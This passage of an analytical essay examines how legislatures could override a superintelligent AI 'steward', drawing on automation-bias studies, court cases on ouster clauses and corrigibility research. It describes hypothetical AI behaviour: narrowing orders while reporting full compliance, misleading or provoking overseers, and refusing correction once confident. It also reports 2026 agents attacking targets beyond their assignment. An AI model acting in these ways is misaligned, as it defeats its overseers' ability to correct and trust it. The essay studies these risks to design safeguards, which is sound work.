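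A steward might have been right for ten years on questions people cannot check, and none of these studies tests an adviser with such a record. The cadets could look at the aircraft, the pathologists were trained for their task, and the risk scores were weak. Recchia's participants could not easily check the answers, but they asked the chatbot only four questions, and it was wrong about a quarter of them.

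Some evidence suggests that people would defer to such a steward more than they did in these experiments. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. The West Point cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers told them the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Deferring would often be sensible, since someone who cannot check the steward's answer has little reason to prefer their own guess.

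Legislatures could challenge an AI more often than the participants in these experiments did. The participants answered alone and had nothing to gain from proving the machine wrong, whereas an opposition party benefits from attacking a reading that the government relies on. Partisan motives would probably increase the number of overrides, but the opposition would have as much reason to attack a correct reading as a mistaken one.

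### When contesting a reading does more harm than good

Suppose that 20 of the steward's 1,000 readings are wrong. If people override 10 per cent of the wrong readings and 1 per cent of the 980 right ones, they correct two errors and create 9.8 new ones on average. The number of errors rises from 20 to 27.8, and about five in six overrides are mistaken.

The override can still be worth having if the errors it removes are worse than the ones it adds. Call the cost of leaving a wrong reading in force *L* and the cost of overriding a right one *K*. The benefit is 2*L* and the harm is 9.8*K*, so the override pays only if *L* is more than 4.9 times *K*. In general, if a share *e* of the readings is wrong, and people override a share *h* of the wrong readings and a share *m* of the right ones, the override pays when

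*L* / *K* > (1 − *e*)*m* / (*eh*).

The rows of the table use different figures. In the row for Recchia and colleagues, each question counts as a reading, and the figures are the rates at which participants departed from the chatbot's original answers.

| Case | Readings that are wrong | Wrong readings overridden | Right readings overridden | Errors per 1,000, before and after | *L* / *K* needed |
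|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 2% | 10% | 1% | 20 → 27.8 | 4.9 |
| People override twice as often | 2% | 20% | 2% | 20 → 35.6 | 4.9 |
| People catch half the errors | 2% | 50% | 1% | 20 → 19.8 | 0.98 |
| A more accurate steward | 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 1 → 10.9 | 100 |
| Clauses on which the steward is often wrong | 40% | 10% | 1% | 400 → 366 | 0.15 |
| Recchia and colleagues' participants | 25% | 37.5% | 18% | 250 → 291 | 1.4 |

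If people override everything twice as often, they make more errors and the required ratio stays at 4.9. Overrides improve when people get better at telling wrong readings from right ones, or concentrate on subjects where the steward is most likely to be wrong. The row with 40 per cent wrong readings uses the accuracy assumed earlier for clauses about the steward's own powers, where even clumsy overseers would do more good than harm.

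The harm from a mistake also depends on the kind of override. A mistaken restraint may lead to deaths but can be reversed quickly, whereas a misreading of "confine" may let the steward keep extra power for years and base later readings on that misreading. For a restraining override, *L* could easily be more than 4.9 times *K*. Enabling overrides are less likely to meet that threshold, because a mistaken one removes a protection.

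This calculation leaves out the time overrides take. If each override takes time worth *C*, the condition for the starting figures becomes 2*L* > 9.8*K* + 11.8*C*, because the legislature passes 11.8 overrides for every two errors it corrects. The calculation also assumes that the possibility of an override does not affect how the steward interprets the charter, and it gives no value to people's control over their own government.

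The calculation also assumes that every reading is either right or wrong, but in disputes about values a reading may be neither. Suppose half of the 9.8 "mistaken" overrides were choices about how much liberty to give up for safety, which a legislature is entitled to make. Only 4.9 mistakes would remain, and the required ratio would fall to 2.45. But somebody would have to decide which disputes were about values, and if the steward decided, it could classify any override it opposed as an error of fact.

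### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, including many of those used in hiring, policing, the courts and road traffic, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular case, and to stop the system safely. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias.

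These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 makes overrides possible, but it does not measure whether people use them well. Knowing that a system can err is a weak safeguard. Recchia's participants knew that their chatbot was sometimes wrong, and they still did worse than if they had accepted its original answers. The Act sets a stricter rule for one use, identifying people at a distance by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

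The article is also about outputs, and a reading is usually part of the reasoning behind an output. An official could use a power like this to reopen a road that the steward had closed. But if nobody challenged the steward's view that "confine" means physical detention, the steward could close another road the next day for the same reason.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on human overseers and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. Overseers may approve a flawed algorithm without real scrutiny, which makes it look legitimate and leaves them to take the blame for its errors. Green would require an agency to show that the proposed oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. By that standard, a society should test whether its legislators can recognise wrong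 readings before it gives a steward any power that depends on that ability.

### Getting legislators to judge for themselves

The earlier proposal that a committee write down its own reading before it sees the steward's could also help here. Participants in all three experiments gave a first answer without help, but none of the researchers compared this with showing people the AI's answer first, so the experiments do not show whether the order reduces deference. Written first readings would still let everyone see how often the committee switched to the steward's reading. For example, its first readings might match the steward's 70 per cent of the time and its final votes 99 per cent. Observers would not know whether the steward had persuaded the committee or the committee had given in. The committee might also defend a bad first reading to avoid embarrassment, so it could keep that reading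 sealed until after the vote.

The steward could also be required to argue against its own readings. Half of Recchia's participants read the chatbot's arguments for both answers before they questioned it. They were more accurate than the others when its original answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. They were no more accurate overall, because they were also less likely to accept its answer when it was right. In terms of the calculation, the arguments raised both *h* and *m*. This requirement would be most useful for clauses that the steward often misreads, where overriding a few more correct readings does little harm.

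Lumbroso suggests that when legislators cannot follow an AI's reasoning, the AI should state, for every important decision, the condition under which it would have decided the other way, in a form that a third party can test. The steward might say that it would have interpreted "confine" broadly if the charter's drafters had ever discussed restrictions on travel. Legislators could check this by searching the record of the drafters' debates, without knowing anything about epidemics. Lumbroso offers examples from his own work with AI, but no controlled test.

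Planted errors could test whether reviewers are paying attention. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose exercises that test whether people notice mistakes in AI advice, using healthcare as their example. Independent auditors could similarly slip wrong readings in among a steward's readings before a committee reviews them, then count how many of the wrong ones it rejects. The auditors would have to withdraw each planted reading before it took effect.

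A reliable measurement would take many planted readings. If the committee caught two out of 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent. Catching 20 out of 200 would narrow the range to roughly 6 to 15 per cent, but 200 false readings could damage trust in the real ones. Auditors could reduce that problem by running the drills with committee staff, away from the published record. A committee that caught every error human auditors had thought to plant might still miss the subtler mistakes of a superintelligent steward. If the steward wrote the planted readings, it could make them easy to spot and give its overseers false confidence.

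Scheduled votes would help with legislators' fear of blame. Under a voluntary system, a legislator has to single out a reading and take responsibility for starting a dispute over it. If the charter put certain readings to a vote automatically, no legislator would have to initiate the challenge. A secret ballot would protect dissenters further, but it would stop voters from holding their representatives to account.

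How many errors legislators catch depends heavily on which readings come up for a vote. If 2 per cent of readings are wrong, a random sample of 50 contains one wrong reading on average, and legislators who catch a tenth of errors would find it about once in ten samples. If all 50 came from clauses on which the steward is wrong 40 per cent of the time, legislators would catch two of the 20 errors. A fixed timetable also cannot make legislators deliberate, as Quebec's renewal of Bill 21 showed.

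The most demanding remedy would be to give a reading no effect until the legislature adopts it. If the legislature found time for only 100 of 1,000 readings, the other 900 would have no force, including 882 that were right. Losing that many correct readings would be too much for routine matters. The rule would also be dangerous where the steward's reading protects people, because a government that wanted to lock people up could defeat the steward's objection by never holding a vote.

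The rule makes more sense for readings that enlarge the steward's own powers. The electronic limits would already end after a fixed period if officials did nothing, and under this rule only a vote to accept the steward's narrow reading of "confine" could extend them. Legislators who feared blame would have less reason to keep quiet, since they would be answerable for voting to continue the limits as well as for voting to end them. They might still approve whatever the steward proposed. To make that harder, the charter could provide that an approval counts only if the legislature has already filed its own reading.

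## Whether the AI would carry out the override

A vote to override a reading takes effect only when somebody acts on it. When legislators override a court, the judges don't have to do anything. In *The Federalist* (1788), Alexander Hamilton argued that courts have only judgment and depend on the executive to give their rulings effect. After Quebec's override of 1988, provincial officials could apply the new sign law without the Supreme Court's help, and judges who thought the law wrong had no staff who could stop them.

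A steward would interpret the charter and carry out the measures that depend on its interpretation. Suppose the legislature rejects its narrow reading of "confine" and orders it to switch off the electronic travel limits. Passes will work at district boundaries again only when the steward, or someone else with the access and skill, changes its software. An override therefore needs either the steward's compliance or a way to carry it out without the steward.

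A restraining override like this one is easier to enforce than an enabling one. People can try their passes to find out whether the steward has stopped, and engineers with their own controls could open the barriers by hand. But if the legislature permits a ban on travel between cities, the steward has to spend months redrawing timetables, checking exemptions and rerouting medical supplies. Nobody can force a system to do skilled work like this well, and if the ban went badly, legislators might be unable to tell whether the steward had held back or had bad luck.

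Switching the whole steward off would be a poor way to enforce a single override. A steward that runs the trains may also distribute medicine, so legislators would hesitate to shut it down over one clause. Drafters could require separate human controls for each function, with staff who practise using them. Those staff would cost money and seldom be needed, and their skills could fade, as clinicians' skills did after they began using AI to find tumours. Without staff who can work the controls, the override would depend entirely on how the steward responds to an order it believes is wrong.

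### How courts read limits on their own power

Judges are in a similar position when a legislature tells them to stay out of a dispute, and they have often found reasons to intervene. In *Anisminic Ltd v Foreign Compensation Commission* (1968), the House of Lords heard from a British company that had lost a mining property in Egypt after the fighting of 1956. Egypt later paid Britain to settle claims of this kind, and a commission decided who should share the money. The commission rejected the company's main claim because the Egyptian organisation that had bought the property was not British. Parliament had provided that the commission's determinations "shall not be called in question in any court of law".

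Lord Reid accepted that this clause protected every real determination, including mistaken ones. But he reasoned that if the commission had based its decision on something it had no power to consider, it had not made a determination at all, and a court could say so without breaching the clause. The commission had no power to consider the buyer's nationality, because the rules did not require an original owner to prove anything about a buyer. Judges had to choose the meaning that preserved their jurisdiction when a clause excluding the courts could reasonably be read in two ways. The company won by three votes to two, according to Oxford University Press's *Errors of law and control of fact-finding*.

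Parliament used stronger words to protect the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against Britain's intelligence services. Under the statute, no court could question the tribunal's decisions, "including decisions as to whether they have jurisdiction". In 2016 the tribunal ruled that a single warrant could authorise action against a whole class of property, and a campaign group challenged the ruling. In *R (on the application of Privacy International) v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held by four votes to three that judges could still correct the tribunal's legal errors. Lord Carnwath wrote that such clauses do not protect legally invalid decisions, and that this principle overrode the clause's plain words. Lord Wilson, dissenting, thought that Parliament's words had only one reasonable meaning and that the court should follow it.

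Lord Carnwath suggested that Parliament might have succeeded by also mentioning "purported" determinations. But he added, though the case did not require it, that courts ultimately decide how far a legislature may exclude them. He was willing to accept milder limits, such as a six-week deadline for challenging planning decisions.

The Supreme Court of Canada went further on 30 July 2026, in *Democracy Watch v. Canada (Attorney General)*. The federal ethics commissioner had found that Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, did not break conflict-of-interest rules when he took part in funding decisions involving a charity. A statute let courts review the commissioner's findings on a few grounds, such as fraud, but not for errors of fact or law. All nine judges held that Parliament could not exclude review in this way, and that debate in Parliament was no substitute for review by the courts. Chief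 Justice Wagner wrote that "an unlimited power is, definitionally, not a legal power" (quoted in Mach, 2026, *Landmark SCC ruling says Parliament can't use privative clauses*).

The statute had apparently satisfied the court's earlier test. Mach explains that a 1981 ruling let legislatures block review of legal questions as long as courts could still review jurisdiction. According to Langlois, the chief justice of the appeal court had thought the clause valid for that reason. *A New Constitutional Guarantee of Judicial Review* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court's new rule leaves open how closely a court must examine such decisions, so the judges can still settle the extent of their own power in later cases.

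The judges had a good reason to resist in all three cases, because each clause would have let some other body decide how far its own powers went. Lord Reid said this "cannot be for the commission". In the 2019 case, Lord Lloyd-Jones endorsed an earlier judge's view that the body administering a law generally cannot also interpret it, because then "the decision-makers would write their own laws". A steward would be in that position. If it applied Lord Reid's method to an override and chose whichever meaning preserved its own power, it would be escaping review by using a rule that judges developed to keep officials under review.

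Judges accept some limits on their power. Four months after *Democracy Watch*, all seven judges in the Bill 21 case agreed that Quebec had met the formal requirements for an override. The outcomes most likely differed because section 33 is part of the constitution, whereas the ethics statute was an ordinary law that conflicted with it. Drafters should therefore put the override in the charter, so that the steward cannot treat it as a lesser rule that conflicts with a higher one.

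### How an override could shrink

The steward would still have to interpret an override written into the charter. Suppose the charter obliges it to obey "every valid override", and the legislature lifts the electronic limits because of a mistaken forecast. The steward might reason, as Lord Reid did, that an order based on an error is not a valid override. Or it might accept the order but read it narrowly. It could decide that "travel limits" meant only people's travel passes, and restore those while keeping driverless cars off the same routes. It would then report full compliance, which would be true on its own reading. This would be harder to notice than a refusal, much as a British court's reinterpretation of a statute is harder to notice than a declaration.

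Drafters could follow Lord Carnwath's hint and require the steward to obey any purported override, but it would be safer to have a parliamentary clerk certify each override and a human court hear complaints that a certificate was false. Otherwise, anyone able to forge an override could command the steward. Lord Reid asked what should happen if an order was a forgery, and the question matters more when an order can stop a country's transport. The steward would verify that the certificate came from the clerk but would not assess the legislature's reasons.

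The charter could also say how to treat an unclear order until that court had ruled on it. If the order restrained the steward, the steward would follow the reading that restrained it more. If the order permitted something the charter would otherwise forbid, the steward would follow the reading that removed less protection. These rules would sometimes cause harm. For example, a steward told to lift its travel limits might also stop clearing roads for ambulances, because clearing them restricts other drivers. The legislature could correct the mistake with a second order, but some patients might already have died.

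The AI will have to interpret these rules, however carefully people draft them. A rule about unclear orders, for example, applies only once the AI acknowledges that an order is unclear. A written duty to obey cannot ensure obedience, so the override depends partly on what the AI is disposed to do.

### Building an AI that accepts correction

An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown even when it judges the correction mistaken. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four minimum requirements. The AI must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report them. And it must preserve people's ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds new systems. Under this last requirement, any software the steward writes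 for driverless cars must also respond when the legislature lifts the travel limits.

Soares and colleagues expected most goal-directed systems to fail these requirements by default. An AI that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal will usually achieve more of that goal if it keeps running and nobody changes the goal. It therefore has a reason to avoid correction even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

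One obvious remedy is to compensate the AI for accepting correction. The researchers studied this with an imaginary shutdown button. The AI is scored on its usual goal unless somebody presses the button, and on shutting down if somebody does. In an invented example of an override, the steward scores 100 if the legislature leaves its travel limits alone and receives a fixed credit if it obeys an override. The legislature is 50 per cent likely to override if the steward does not interfere. The steward could reduce that chance to 20 per cent by misleading legislators, or raise it to 80 per cent by provoking them. Either tactic lowers its score from 100 to 95 if no override follows. The table gives its expected score.

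| Credit for obeying an override | Leave legislators alone | Mislead them | Provoke them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | 84 | 51 |
| 100 | 100 | 96 | 99 |
| 150 | 125 | 106 | 139 |

The steward scores highest by misleading legislators if the credit is 40, and by provoking them if it is 150. It leaves them alone only when the credit is close to what it would have scored without an override. Soares and colleagues proved the general version of this result. They also examined utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the credit so that the AI expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button.

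Indifference removes the simple incentives in the table but creates other problems. The AI will not make even a tiny sacrifice to ensure that the systems it builds can also be stopped, because the adjustment makes up for whatever it loses in a shutdown. It also behaves as though nobody will ever press the button, which distorts how it treats bad luck. In the researchers' example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the AI on heads and nothing on tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, it expects 10, because it counts only the tosses that leave the button unpressed, and those are all heads. By the same logic, a steward whose epidemic plan was failing might try to bring about an override, and legislators would believe they had acted on their own initiative.

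Penalties for manipulation do not solve the problem either. Soares and colleagues argue that a penalty gives the AI a reason to look for forms of influence that the penalty does not cover. They would rather build a system that never has an incentive to manipulate, but they concluded that no known design met all their conditions. They also found it difficult to define shutting down. If an AI operating heavy machinery on a building site stopped at once, it could injure people nearby, but making the site safe first could require parts of the AI to keep running for days.

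These theorems describe an AI that maximises a precisely defined score. Developers train today's language models largely on text and on judgments about their answers, so the theorems do not directly predict how those models behave. The theorems would matter more for a steward trained to achieve outcomes, such as fewer infections, because every restraint on it would reduce its measured success.

### When obedience pays

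An AI might instead accept correction because it regards people's decisions as evidence of what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants whatever a human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If the human always chooses correctly, the robot never loses by letting the human decide, because the human will allow a good action and stop a harmful one.

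People do not always choose correctly, and a simpler version of the game shows how much their mistakes matter. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, and humans judge it wrongly with probability *ε*. If the AI acts without asking, it expects

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 10(2*p* − 1).

If it defers, a good action goes ahead unless the humans wrongly stop it, and a bad one goes ahead only if they wrongly allow it. The AI then expects

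10*p*(1 − *ε*) − 10(1 − *p*)*ε* = 10(*p* − *ε*).

Deferring is therefore at least as good as acting only if the humans' error rate, *ε*, is no higher than the AI's own chance of being wrong, 1 − *p*.

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Expected value of acting | Expected value of deferring to humans who err 10% of the time | Highest human error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
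| 60% | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

An AI that obeys because obeying serves its goals will stop obeying as it becomes more confident in its own judgment. If the steward in the earlier example knew that it read 99 per cent of disputed clauses correctly, it would defer only to overseers who erred at most 1 per cent of the time, so it would not defer to the legislature, which errs 30 per cent of the time.

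Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same tension with a more realistic kind of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They let the AI's belief about an action's value follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The gain from deferring, compared with the AI's best alternative, is then

*Δ* = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| P(*C*).

The first term represents the information in the humans' decision, with *π*′ measuring how much more likely they are to approve an action as its value rises. The second term represents what the AI would expect to lose if humans reversed its choice at random, with P(*C*) being the chance that they reverse it. As the AI becomes more certain, *σ*² shrinks and so does the value of asking. The researchers illustrate this with a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger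 a big red off switch. A superintelligent AI might similarly consider a legislature unfit to override it.

A later paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), supports the result by proving that, under several models of imperfect human judgment, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it remains uncertain.

Designers could try to keep the steward uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an AI with more doubt than the evidence justifies becomes less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from, which would be large for a steward managing an epidemic. Too little doubt is more dangerous, because the AI defers according to how reliable it thinks it is. If a flaw in training made the steward misread clauses about its own powers 40 per cent of the time, and it estimated that rate accurately, it would defer to legislators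 who err 30 per cent of the time. But the flaw might also leave it 99 per cent confident in its readings, and then it would not defer on the clauses where people most need to correct it.

An uncertain AI may still resist an override if it is sure of its goal and unsure only how to achieve it. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and willing to learn, yet it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. A steward that read the charter by predicting what people would endorse after reflection could have the same problem. It might be unsure which travel limits they would endorse but certain that their reflective judgment was the right standard. It would then discount an override as only people's present opinion.

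### Obeying without deciding who is right

The natural reply is that compliance should not depend on the AI's estimate of who is right. The steward would publish its own view of the travel limits and lift them even if it thought they should stay. People already expect this of officials, such as the British civil servants who follow a written direction after objecting. Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes a somewhat similar approach by giving the company's official processes the final say on safety and oversight.

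Besides the value of democratic control, the reply rests on the difficulty of detecting the steward's errors. A steward that is confident in its reading of the charter cannot tell from the inside whether that reading is correct. If it obeys only when it has doubts, it will correct the errors it already suspects and keep the others. Overseers also cannot measure the steward's accuracy on questions they cannot answer, so they would have to take its word for how much it should defer to them.

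Critics can object that an obedient AI is easier to misuse. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained language models on different constitutions. One described a virtuous agent with its own projects and sense of worth, and another a subordinate agent whose goals humans set. They tested how far each model endorsed or displayed behaviour that would threaten humanity in a far more capable AI, such as seeking power or freedom from monitoring. They also tested how readily each model helped with ordinary wrongdoing, such as making weapons or spreading misinformation. The subordinate models were the safest on the first test but the most willing to help with ordinary wrongdoing. The virtuous models were especially unwilling to help with it, but further training made them more dangerous on the first test.

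The study used models much weaker than a steward, and some of its results came only from asking models what they agreed with. Its subordinate models had also learned to defer to human authority in general, so a user with bad intentions could direct them. A steward that obeyed only certified overrides could still refuse an individual minister or passenger. But it would be vulnerable to anyone who captured the body that passes overrides, so there must be some orders that an override cannot authorize.

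A second objection is that strict obedience could cause a disaster the steward had foreseen. Suppose legislators misread a table of figures and lift the travel limits on the day a deadlier strain arrives. The steward could warn them at once and ask for another vote, but if they refused, it would have to lift the limits and people would die. An exception for disasters would be hard to limit, because the steward would decide when it applied. A steward 99 per cent sure that a restraint would kill thousands would have as little reason to accept it as the steward in the off-switch game.

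The case for strict obedience is weaker when the order requires the steward to act. If the steward thinks a travel ban will trap people without medicine, the charter could let it refuse to enforce the ban, provided it hands the controls to human staff and does not hinder them. It would be like a doctor who refuses to perform a procedure but does not stop a colleague from performing it. This works only where human staff can take over. If nobody else could run the trains, the steward's refusal would amount to a veto, and legislators would have to either require its help or give up the ban.

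In practice, nobody knows how to guarantee such a disposition in a superintelligent AI. Training can reward a model for obeying overrides in tests, but the model could learn to obey only the kinds of override that appear in tests, or only when people are likely to check. Its behavior in a minor dispute over timetables would be limited evidence of what it would do if it believed that thousands of lives depended on disobeying.

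### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

Events in 2026 showed that AI agents do not yet reliably keep to limits much simpler than an override. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

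In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation would score them. If that is right, pursuing the goal they were scored on was enough to take the agents beyond their assignment, without any hostility to people.

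In a more controlled test, the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated an early version of GPT-6 Astra with some of its safeguards switched off. The model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The test conditions were artificial, and two models are too few to show a trend, but the result does not support the hope that more capable models will respect limits better because they understand them better.

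None of these agents defied a formal override, and the reports do not show how each one understood its limits. An agent may misjudge where its assignment ends, or it may know and carry on anyway. Clearer instructions would help only with misjudgment. To look for the difference, a steward's designers could ask a model to state the limits of an order before it acts and compare its answer with what it then does. They could also use deliberately unclear orders to override interpretations it had argued for, and check whether it read those orders more narrowly than a panel of independent readers did.

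OpenAI could respond to these failures because it still controlled the machines and could do without the model. A society that depended on a steward for food, transport and medicine would be much less free to stop using it. It could keep more of that freedom by handing over one function at a time. It could also wait to extend the steward's powers until legislators had overridden it on something important, the steward had carried out the order in full, and human staff had shown they could run the function if it ever failed to comply.
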